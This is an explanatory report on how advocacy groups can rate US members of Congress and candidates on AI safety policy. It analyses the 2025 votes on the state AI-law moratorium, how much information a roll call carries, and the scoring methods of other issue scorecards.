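# Designing candidate ratings and pledges on AI safety policy

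## What ratings and pledges do, and why AI policy is hard to rate

Advocacy groups in the United States have long rated politicians on single issues such as the environment, guns, abortion and taxes. A group compares each politician's votes and statements with its own position and publishes the result, usually as a number or a letter grade. Some groups also ask candidates to sign pledges about what they will do in office. Groups that want stronger rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use both methods, but Congress has held few votes on the issue and the leading proposals change within months.

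### Kinds of rating

A scorecard is a published table that gives each politician a score or grade on one issue by a stated method. It is based on past conduct, mainly roll calls, which are votes in which the clerk records each legislator's choice by name. Many scorecards also count cosponsorship, a legislator's formal signature in support of a bill, which is easy to give and does not bring the bill to a vote. Politicians do not need to cooperate and cannot prevent publication. But a table of votes covers only people who already hold office.

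Questionnaires can cover candidates who have no voting record. A group sends the same written questions to every candidate in a race and publishes the answers. Candidates who leave questions unanswered may oppose the policy, be wary of committing to a position, or lack the staff to respond. A voter guide compares the candidates for one office side by side, with or without grades, using their votes, questionnaire answers, speeches and campaign websites.

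A group that endorses a candidate asks its supporters to back them, and often adds volunteers, advertising or money, as far as tax and election law allows. A list of endorsements is a poor ranking of candidates' views, because agreement on the issue is only one factor in the decision. For example, a group may endorse a lukewarm ally in a close race and ignore a firm one in a safe seat.

A pledge is a written promise about future conduct in office that a candidate signs and a group publishes. The AI Pact is a recent example. Courts will not enforce a pledge, so the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment when the group or an opponent points out that a later vote contradicts it. A pledge is therefore a different kind of evidence from a scorecard, which reports what a politician has already done. If a group adds ten points to a score for signing a pledge, readers cannot tell from the total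 how much comes from the politician's record and how much from the promise.

### The percentage score

The ordinary score is a percentage. The group picks a set of votes, decides which side of each it favors, and computes:

score = 100 × (votes on the group's side) ÷ (votes counted)

Even when a rating is just a percentage of votes, small rules can change it. Suppose a member took the group's side in 7 of 10 chosen votes, voted the other way in 2 and missed 1. If the group counts absences against members, the score is 70%. If it drops missed votes, the score is 7 out of 9, or 78%.

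With two votes, every member who attends both scores 0, 50 or 100. In general, n votes allow n + 1 scores, spaced 100/n points apart, so one vote changes a member's score by 10 points on a ten-vote scorecard and by 50 on a two-vote one.

Chance also plays a larger part when a score rests on only a few votes. If votes are independent draws from all the AI votes that might come up, a member who would side with the group on 70% of them has a 49% chance of scoring 100 on two votes, a 42% chance of scoring 50, and a 9% chance of scoring 0. A member who agrees with the group only half the time still has a one in four chance of a perfect score on two votes, compared with about one in a thousand on ten. Two votes therefore carry very little information, and ten probably carry less than this arithmetic suggests, because party leaders tend to press members in the same direction each time and so real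 votes are not independent.

Middle scores are also ambiguous, because two members can each score 50 while taking opposite sides on every vote the group counted.

### Who uses ratings

Voters want to compare the two or three candidates on their ballot, so a table of 535 incumbents that leaves out challengers is of little use to them. There seems to be demand for that comparison. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. As they report it, the question combined the two subjects, so the figure doesn't show how many of those voters worry about advanced AI models and how many about their electricity bills.

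Donors want to know where their money would make a difference, so they look for candidates who would lead on the issue. A percentage doesn't show whether a member wrote a bill or voted for it because the party did. Journalists need a number they can trace to a particular vote or quotation, by a method they can defend if a press secretary complains. Legislators' staff care most about whether the group will score the next vote and how much the wrong choice would lower their boss's grade.

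These needs conflict. Staff can plan around a list of votes that the group fixes and announces in advance, but the list is less useful to voters if a candidate's most revealing act that year was a speech in October.

### The AI policies on which politicians differ

"AI safety" covers at least seven policies on which a politician can take a side:

- Frontier regulation means rules aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models, such as mandatory testing, incident reporting or a power to block a release.
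- Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The 2025 votes in Congress on a state-law moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years, concerned one form of it.
- Liability rules settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. A close relative is the "duty of care", an obligation on developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators debated letting the commerce secretary request proof of those steps.
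- Export controls limit which countries may buy advanced AI chips.
- Child-safety bills mostly concern chatbots. The GUARD Act, one of several such bills in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would require age verification.
- Data-center policy covers electricity prices, water, zoning and, at the far end, a data-center moratorium, meaning a temporary halt on building.
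- A pause would stop the development of more capable AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban work on superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, as LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported in September.

A candidate's position on one of these issues is weak evidence of their position on the others. Frontier regulation and preemption show this best, because drafters keep putting them in the same bill. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill includes independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork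 of state rules. Four months later three other House members, again from both parties, outlined a SAFE AI Act with safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. One of them called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, 2026). A questionnaire that asked only whether a candidate supports binding rules for frontier developers would record a yes for both groups, without showing that they disagree about whether states can go further than the federal rules.

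A vote on a combined bill is even harder to interpret. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Supporters of frontier rules can reject a package like that. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, called another federal draft, GAAIA, the best attempt so far at a framework for frontier AI, but argued in the same commentary that Congress should not pass it in its current form. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. A senator who took that advice would cast the same "nay" vote as colleagues who want no regulation at all.

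Preemption also covers a range of positions. The White House's March 2026 framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws protecting children and their zoning authority over AI infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A politician who followed the framework could oppose a state's frontier AI law, support that state's child-protection law, and defend a county's right to refuse a data center.

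Positions on other AI issues can diverge just as easily. A senator may want to keep chips from China so that American developers stay ahead, and oppose frontier regulation for the same reason. The data-center moratorium bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction until Congress provides for federal review of AI products before release, protects consumers from higher energy costs, and ensures that workers share in the gains. A cosponsor may care about only one of those conditions. Party membership only partly indicates where a lawmaker stands. Democrats generally favor stricter regulation than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" within both parties.

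### Federal AI legislation as of December 2026

Congress has passed no law regulating frontier AI. At the start of August, a tracker of selected topics by the law firm Steptoe listed one enacted AI law: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which criminalizes publishing sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Two more bills had passed one chamber, the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes in the Senate and the KIDS Act, which includes chatbot rules for minors, in the House. Bipartisan Senate talks on a safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have released an outline but no bill text. Export controls are closest to enactment. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three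 chip-export bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI has become an issue in their contest for Senate majority leader. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter asking both contenders for a plan from the first day, including possible limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The challenger, Chris Van Hollen, responded with proposals for mandatory independent evaluation, developer liability, stronger export controls and a joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). When the new Congress convenes in January, every bill that has not become law lapses, along with its list of cosponsors.

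### Four difficulties

Anyone who rates politicians on AI runs into four difficulties: few votes, candidates without a record, strategic behavior and rapid change.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but few have come to a vote because party leaders largely control what reaches the floor. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). An empty voting record is therefore evidence about the leadership and hardly any about the member. When a vote does happen, it may cover many issues at once. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, and most members who vote for it this winter would do so with or without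 the chip provisions. A vote on an omnibus bill, which combines many unrelated measures, is weak evidence for the same reason.

Challengers, here meaning all candidates who do not hold the office they seek, have no votes in that office to count. Voters also know the least about them. Hickenlooper's letter mentions Democratic wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where the party had not won a Senate race in decades. Those winners had no Senate record on AI, so a scorecard based on Senate roll calls could not have graded them before the election, when a grade would have been useful.

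Politicians also respond to being rated. A legislator can get credit without risk by cosponsoring a bill that has no prospect of a vote. A candidate can endorse "AI safety legislation" in terms so broad that nobody objects. The phrase has become very broad, since OpenAI itself was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in September, according to LaCasse. Raters may be tempted to count the votes that make their friends look good, or to soften the rubric (the written rule for what evidence earns which grade) when it would hurt a favored party or a large donor.

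AI policy is also hard to rate because the proposals change within months. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By the end of July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had written that draft, were both backing the FRONTIER Act. By November, the SAFE AI Act outline had proposed a federal floor with room for stronger state laws. A candidate who gave the same answer about "the federal AI bill" in June and November would have been talking about two different bills.

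## The 2025 votes on blocking state AI laws: which votes to score

Anyone rating Congress on AI will probably start with the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, because all 100 senators and nearly every House member voted on a measure that involved it. A House committee voted to keep the moratorium, the full House passed a budget bill that contained it, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. None of these three votes does much to distinguish members from one another.

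### The moratorium's path through Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans were assembling the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, an omnibus bill with much of President Trump's domestic agenda, including tax cuts and more money for defense and immigration enforcement. One clause would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws, laws that treat AI like everything else, and laws that make AI easier to deploy, according to the text in Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*. The clause did not replace the state rules with federal safety rules. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported that the wording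 came from Representative Jay Obernolte and members of the House AI task force. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, told colleagues that the country needed a national standard but conceded that Congress had not yet found one.

Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the clause. It failed 24 to 29, according to the action sheet for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Two other Democratic amendments to the same part of the bill failed by the same vote, as did Pallone's motion to recess until 9 a.m. the next day. Among the Democrats who backed Pallone's amendment, Doris Matsui opposed preemption, while Scott Peters said it might be appropriate for AI but objected to the length of the ban.

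The House held no separate vote on the clause when the bill reached the floor. It passed the whole bill, in roll call 145, by 215 to 214 with one member voting "present". The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) breaks the vote down by party: 215 Republicans in favor, two against and one present, with all 212 voting Democrats against. The two Republican opponents were Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, as Caldwell (2025), in *House Passes 'Big, Beautiful' Budget Bill*, reported. (The vote took place on the morning of May 22. House records list it under May 21 because a legislative day can run past midnight, which matters to anyone who matches votes by date.)

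The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, negotiated a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws on child online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. By Cruz's account in the Congressional Record (2025), the deal would have passed easily, but the other side backed out a couple of hours before the vote. Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested deleting the moratorium by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead, and the Senate struck the moratorium 99 to 1. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the same count, as vote 363, and records the compromise as withdrawn. Cruz also voted to delete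 the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The lopsided result hides a disagreement. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien quoted the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as saying that the moratorium had looked hours earlier as if it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting with the losing side. A scorecard based on vote 363 alone would give Cruz a perfect score for defending state AI laws. A roll call on the five-year compromise would have been far more useful to a rater, because senators who wanted some preemption would have had to vote for it in public.

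### AI votes after July 2025

The moratorium did not get another separate floor vote. In November 2025, House leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill, over opposition from members of both parties, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). In December, President Trump acted against state AI laws by executive order, which required no vote. Members who objected could only sponsor or cosponsor the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the order. The bill was still awaiting action the following June.

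Both chambers have passed other AI bills since the Senate vote. Steptoe lists these, in a tracker that covers only selected topics:

| Date | Chamber | Bill | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | House | Consumer Safety Technology Act | Pilot program using AI for product safety |
| November 19, 2025 | House | Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Yearly assessment of terrorist use of AI |
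| January 13, 2026 | Senate | DEFIANCE Act | Right to sue over sexual deepfakes |
| January 20, 2026 | House | AI for Main Street Act | AI training for small businesses |
| January 20, 2026 | House | AI-WISE Act | AI-literacy material for small businesses |
| February 23, 2026 | House | Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act | AI resources for small businesses |
| June 29, 2026 | House | KIDS Act | Child-safety package with chatbot rules |

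Both chambers often pass uncontroversial bills by voice vote or without objection, so a rater has to check the clerk's records to see whether each bill had a roll call. No bill in the table regulates frontier AI. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected and that the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect residents from data-center costs. That bill belongs under data-center policy.

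Export controls have mostly reached the floor inside larger bills. In 2025 the Senate's defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips over buyers in countries such as China. This winter's defense bill also contains chip provisions. As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have held a roll call vote on frontier AI regulation.

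### How much information a vote carries

A vote helps a rater tell members apart only to the extent that the rater could not have predicted it. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. If a share *p* of members votes yes and the rest vote no, the average information in one member's vote is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even split gives 1 bit and a unanimous vote gives 0. For the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Someone who guessed that every senator voted yes would be wrong about only one of the 100, so reading the list of names adds very little information.

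By this measure roll call 145 looks ideal. At 215 to 214 it carries almost exactly 1 bit. But a rater already knows which party each member belongs to, and what matters is the uncertainty that remains after that. To find it, apply the formula inside each party and average the results, weighting each party by its number of votes. All the Democrats voted the same way, so they contribute nothing. Among the Republicans who voted yes or no, 2 of 217 voted no, which gives 0.076 bits. The average is therefore:

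(217 ÷ 429) × 0.076 + (212 ÷ 429) × 0 ≈ 0.04 bits

Party membership accounts for about 96% of the information in the vote. Guessing each member's vote from party alone would get 427 of the 429 votes right. Counting the one "present" as a third kind of vote raises the information that party doesn't account for to only 0.06 bits.

| Vote | Result | Bits per member | Bits left once party is known |
|---|---|---|---|
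| Committee amendment to delete the moratorium | 24–29 | 0.99 | 0 |
| House passage of the omnibus bill | 215–214 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Senate deletion of the moratorium | 99–1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Senate amendment to end wind and solar credits | 21–79 | 0.74 | about 0.5 |

The committee figure assumes that every member voted with their party. With Republicans holding 53 Senate seats, the near-unanimous Senate vote separates members of the same party slightly better than the near-even House vote does, but both figures are close to zero.

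The table includes the wind and solar amendment, which is unrelated to AI, because the Senate voted on it during the same session as the moratorium and it shows what a more useful result looks like. If all 21 supporters were Republicans, as seems likely for a proposal to end clean-energy credits, the party split 21 to 32, and knowing a senator's party still left, on average, about half a bit of uncertainty about their vote. If an AI vote split a party that way, a rater could use it to decide which of the party's members to look at more closely.

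Because roll call 145 split almost entirely along party lines, it adds nothing to the party labels on the ballot for a voter choosing between a Democrat and a Republican in November. In a primary, where all the candidates usually belong to one party, it can't help voters choose unless one of the candidates is Massie or Davidson.

Public statements suggest that members' views are less uniform than their votes. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their statements and the bills they had sponsored. Mathur classed nearly 70% of Republicans as generally positive toward AI and nearly 60% of Democrats as generally critical. Most of the others were mixed, and fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite side. Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective, and it measured attitudes to AI in general rather than support for safety rules. Even so, guessing from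 party would have been right only about two-thirds of the time for Mathur's categories, compared with more than 99% for votes on roll call 145.

Bits measure only how hard a vote is to predict, so a close, cross-party vote on the name of a post office would score well. The figures are also averages, and a rare dissent can carry many more bits than the average. Tillis's no carries 6.6 bits because only one senator in a hundred voted that way, but this doesn't show why he did, and he had already announced that he would oppose the whole budget bill.

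### Is a vote for a budget bill a vote for one clause?

Center for American Progress Action, a Democratic-aligned group, argues that it is. In a report published during the 2026 campaign, it treats roll call 145 as a vote for the moratorium by each of the 215 Republicans, several of whom were by then promising voters local control over data centers. These members voted to pass a text that contained the clause, and the Senate's later decision to remove the clause does not change what they voted for.

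More than the bill's text supports the group's position. The bill passed by one vote, so any supporter could have defeated it by switching to no, and could have used that power to demand that leaders remove the clause. The committee had openly debated the moratorium more than a week before, and Representative Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, pointed out that he had also raised it during the floor debate. Also, if groups never count omnibus votes, party leaders can protect any unpopular measure by putting it in a bill their members can't risk opposing.

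But some members did not know what was in the bill. On June 3, less than two weeks after the vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had been unaware of the moratorium clause and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that she also promised to oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium still in it. Two days later she told a House hearing, as MeriTalk reported, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security." The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) notes that the bill ran to 1,037 pages and that members had about eight hours overnight to read the final version. The other Republican in that article who had missed a provision, Mike Flood of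 Nebraska, regretted a clause about judges' contempt powers, so raters should not cite him on AI. A scorecard that counted only roll call 145 would give Greene a zero on state AI laws, the same score as Obernolte, whom Guthrie named as a source of the clause.

Members can also conveniently claim they didn't know about a clause once it becomes unpopular, and a rater can't check that claim. How they voted after the clause was removed is better evidence. On July 3 the House approved the Senate's version, without the moratorium, by 218 to 214, which the Clerk of the House lists as roll call 190. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 189* (2025) numbers the same vote 189, so the two sources can't be merged by vote number alone. The Senate had also changed other parts of the bill, so this is not a clean experiment. But if the moratorium had been driving many votes in May, removing it should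 have changed more of them in July.

Groups working on other issues could score the same vote with equal justification. The League of Conservation Voters' *Raising Energy Costs and Providing Polluter Giveaways to Cut Taxes for Billionaires* counts roll call 145 as an environmental vote, with "no" as the correct side, and a group concerned with Medicaid or immigration could do the same. Each scorecard would then give Massie and Davidson credit for a position on its own issue, whatever their reasons for voting no, and all the scorecards would mostly measure party affiliation.

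The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. Roll call 145 is good evidence of what members are responsible for, but poor evidence of how they would vote on AI if the question came up alone. In that vote, 215 members helped pass a bill that would have blocked state AI laws for a decade, and voters may reasonably hold that against them whether or not the members read it. But raters present a percentage score as evidence of how members would vote on AI itself, so they should leave this vote out of it. They can still publish the vote next to the score, with a plain label such as "voted for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws".

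Members of the Energy and Commerce Committee who voted against Pallone's amendment cannot say they didn't know about the moratorium, because deleting it was the only thing the amendment did. The report from Center for American Progress Action singles out four Republicans who did so, Gabe Evans, John James, Tom Kean and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, and says they voted for the moratorium three times in committee and once on the floor. Apart from the amendment vote, these were votes on packages: the communications part of the bill, the committee's full set of recommendations, and the bill itself. A scorecard that counted all four votes equally would treat three decisions to support the party's budget as decisions about AI.

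The label also has to match the text. According to the same report, the moratorium would have stripped local governments of control over data centers, but the clause never uses the words "data center". The group infers the effect from a definition of AI systems that included hardware and from exemptions that mentioned zoning and permits. The inference is reasonable, since the National Conference of State Legislatures read the bill the same way at the time. But a scorecard that relies on it has to assume both that a vote on the whole bill was a vote on this clause and that the clause covered data centers. A scorecard should not print "Voted to ban local control of data centers" as a description of the vote, because that is the group's conclusion.

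### Bills that combine federal rules with preemption

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws and offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so most people who wanted stronger AI rules opposed it. The 2026 proposals combine blocking state laws with federal safety rules, and people who want stronger rules disagree about whether to support them.

The main example is the draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The 269-page Great American AI Act would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House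 Democrats came out against it within hours. LawAI wanted it amended before passage, and the safety group quoted by Roll Call thought it too weak.

Suppose this draft had come to a vote. Members who want both federal safety rules and preemption would vote yes, and those who want neither would vote no. Members who want only one would have to decide which half of the bill matters more, and could vote either way. A yes vote would therefore show only that a member wants at least one of the two policies, and a no vote only that the member doesn't want both. If the four possible combinations of views were equally common and the torn members split evenly, the vote would give a rater 0.19 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about a member's position on federal safety rules, and the same amount about preemption. A rater would learn little about either policy even if the vote were evenly split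 and divided both parties.

Trahan supported Pallone's amendment in May 2025 and co-wrote a three-year preemption thirteen months later. She may have changed her mind, or she may have held all along that states should give way only when Congress puts real rules in place. Her record is equally consistent with both, but a scorecard with a single column for preemption is too crude to distinguish them and would mark her record as a reversal.

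A yes vote also means different things depending on the alternative, so a rater has to say which alternative it is comparing the bill with. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws, and would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption wording. A vote for such a bill might be a vote for stronger rules if the alternative is no federal law, but a vote to prevent them if the alternative is the rival bill.

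The best solution is to score amendments. An amendment to delete preemption from a frontier bill, or to add a power to block unsafe models, isolates one question, as Pallone's amendment did. If final passage is the only roll call, a group can still score members on whether they voted in line with its own judgment of the package, as long as it publishes that judgment and its reasons beforehand. Two groups that both favor strong AI rules might then give the same senator opposite marks. The marks would accurately reflect a disagreement among advocates, and readers can follow it if neither group labels its column simply "AI safety". A group that can't settle on a position should leave the vote out of the total and print the member's explanation.

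### Four tests for a scorable vote

*The vote should be on the issue.* A practical check is whether the AI provision could have failed while the rest of the bill went ahead. That was true of Pallone's amendment and the Senate's vote to strike, but not of roll call 145. A bill entirely about AI can still fail this test for frontier regulation if it combines safety rules with preemption, because legislators can't vote on the safety rules separately.

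*The vote should be close.* There is no natural cutoff, but a rater might set a minimum minority somewhere between one-tenth, where a vote carries 0.47 bits of information, and one-fifth, where it carries 0.72. Raters should announce the cutoff before they know which votes it will exclude. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote fails under any sensible cutoff.

*The vote should not be purely partisan.* The figure to use is the information left in the vote once party is known. If the parties are the same size and a tenth of one crosses over, about 0.23 bits remain, roughly six times as much as in roll call 145. This test would exclude the committee vote on Pallone's amendment, even though the amendment posed the question more clearly than any other measure House members voted on. A rater who finds the exclusion too harsh could list such votes separately as party-line votes, so readers can see that they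 mainly record party discipline.

*The group should announce in advance that it will score the vote, and which side it favors.* This prevents the group from choosing votes after seeing who voted which way, and it gives members fair notice. The League of Conservation Voters usually tells members only that it will consider including a vote, but it firmly committed to scoring the budget bill. Center for American Progress Action published its report on the moratorium more than a year after the House voted. Advance notice has the drawback of changing the behavior the score is meant to measure. Some members will vote to get a better grade, and others will try to avoid a recorded vote, as Cruz proposed in the Senate.

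None of the three moratorium votes passes all four tests. In the next Congress, the vote most likely to pass them would be on a preemption amendment offered on the floor to a frontier AI bill, since both parties have members who want states to keep their powers and members who want a single national standard. A group that wants such a vote to count should publish its position when the amendment is filed and ask a sponsor to insist on a roll call, as Blackburn did.

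## How groups on other issues score members when votes are few

Like AI policy advocates, groups on some other issues have few roll-call votes on which to grade members of Congress. Most of these groups also score what members sign, mainly bills and public letters. Two scorecards from 2026, one on Palestinian rights and one on intellectual property, explain their methods in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

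### The Palestine scorecard

The *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2026) from Americans for Justice in Palestine Action (AJP Action) covers 17 pieces of legislation and 18 public letters. The group supports nine of the measures, such as a bill to stop bomb sales to Israel, and opposes eight, such as sanctions on the International Criminal Court. A member earns 3 points for sponsoring or cosponsoring a measure the group supports, 2 for voting on its side and 1 for signing a letter it agrees with. A member loses the same number of points for doing the same on the opposing side. Missed votes and unsigned letters count as zero, and the score is the total.

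| Grade | Returning House member | First-term House member | House members graded | Senators graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 or more | 13 or more | 30 | 4 |
| B | 12 to 19 | 10 to 12 | 26 | 13 |
| C | −2 to 11 | 4 to 9 | 89 | 22 |
| D | −12 to −3 | 0 to 3 | 73 | 7 |
| F | −13 or less | −1 or less | 215 | 54 |

Senators have slightly different cut-offs. First-term members also have their own cut-offs, because about half the items date from the previous Congress and the group did not want to lock newcomers out of high or low marks. In practice, the first-term scale is harsher. A returning House member needs 57% of the maximum score for an A, while a first-term member needs 68%. Among members who did nothing, a returning member gets a C and a first-term member gets a D. If a member's only recorded action is signing a letter the group dislikes, a returning member still gets a C, but a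 first-term member gets an F.

AJP Action did not grade three members because they took office in 2026, after the period the scorecard covers. It also said it would not grade members who had withdrawn from re-election. Yet it graded all 100 senators, including Dick Durbin, Tina Smith and Jeanne Shaheen, who had announced they would not run again.

The 2024 edition covered only Democrats and counted only items after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Unlike the 2026 edition, it scored public statements, combining them with votes, letters and cosponsorships into a weighted percentage. House members' scores depended mostly on votes and letters. Senators had fewer chances to vote or sign, so their scores depended more on their statements.

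AJP Action gave an A to four House members in 2024 and to 30 in 2026. The group's *2026 Congressional Scorecards Are Out* (2026) credits public pressure for the increase. Some of the increase may well be real, but the two counts aren't comparable because the group also replaced a percentage with a total and scored a longer record. It could find out how much of the increase is real by regrading the 2024 record under the 2026 rules.

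### The intellectual property scorecard

Two former directors of the US patent office chair the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which wants stronger patents and copyrights. *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2026), C4IP's third edition, grades 531 members on votes, bills and advocacy across four Congresses, with more weight on the latest two. The bills include 35 on patents and 24 on copyright from the current Congress. C4IP judged 21 of the patent bills harmful, and members lose points for supporting a harmful bill.

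The first edition of C4IP's *Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2024) set out its weights in full. C4IP sorted bills into three classes of importance, worth 1, 0.75 and 0.5 points. A vote or cosponsorship earned the bill's value, and sponsorship earned double. A major speech or an official letter to a federal agency earned 1 point, and lesser advocacy earned 0.5. C4IP then based each letter grade on the member's total, the balance of helpful and harmful acts, and how the member compared with the rest of Congress. It gave no fixed cut-offs, so a member's staff could not work out how many points would raise the grade.

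C4IP found only eleven votes to count over three Congresses. Six were voice votes or unanimous consent, in which the Senate passes a measure because nobody objects, but the group still credited senators for them. Fifty-nine senators scored between 0 and 2.5, almost entirely from unanimous consent, so some may have earned their points while absent. IPWatchdog's *Despite Growing Number of IP Advocates in Congress, C4IP Scorecard Finds Weak* (2026) reports that many members in the third edition also registered a score only through unanimous consent or roll calls. A rater of AI policy should give no credit for unanimous consent.

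In the 2024 results, more than 300 members scored between 0 and 1.5, and 99 of them scored 0.5 or less. Nearly seven in ten members got a C or C−. In 2026, 64% got a C or lower, while the share with a B+ or better rose from 2% to 11%. Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis scored roughly ten times as much as anyone else. A C here mostly means that the member has paid no attention to the subject, but readers used to school grades will take it to mean mediocre.

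Long lists of bills also raise the risk of clerical errors. In May 2026 C4IP announced that a data error had left out six bills, and it changed the grades of Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Gregory Murphy. It printed a dated correction at the front of the report, which is good practice for anyone grading hundreds of people.

### Sums and percentages

Percentages are the older method, and Poole (1981) described groups that typically based them on 10 to 30 votes. AJP Action and C4IP both use sums instead. Choosing between a percentage and a sum can reverse the order in which members rank.

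Suppose a group uses AJP Action's point values and supports six bills, opposes two, scores three votes and backs four letters. Ames cosponsors five of the supported bills and both of the opposed ones, votes with the group two times out of three, and signs three letters. Brandt cosponsors one supported bill and votes with the group all three times. Cole cosponsors no bills, signs no letters and misses every vote.

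| Member | Points for | Points against | Sum | Share of points from acts taken | Share of all possible points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 22 | 8 | 14 | 73% | 65% |
| Brandt | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 44% |
| Cole | 0 | 0 | 0 | No score | 18% |

Ames ranks first by the sum because she did more, while Brandt ranks first by the first percentage because she never opposed the group. The sum gives Cole the same zero as a member who cosponsored two bills on each side. The first percentage is more accurate here because it would give that member 50% and leave Cole's score blank.

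The last column divides by everything a member could have done, and counts not cosponsoring an opposed bill as a good act, so Cole earns 18% without doing anything. Similarly, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) told Congress that members would get credit for cosponsoring bills it endorsed or for not cosponsoring bills it opposed.

A score that adds up points also depends on how many chances a member had to gain or lose them. Most Republican senators on AJP Action's scorecard have between −11 and −13 points, but Jim Banks has −25 and John Curtis −23. Both served in the House until January 2025, and every measure the group opposes has a House bill number. The most likely explanation is that their scores include House votes their new colleagues never had to cast. Adam Schiff, one of only two Democratic senators with an F, also moved from the House to the Senate.

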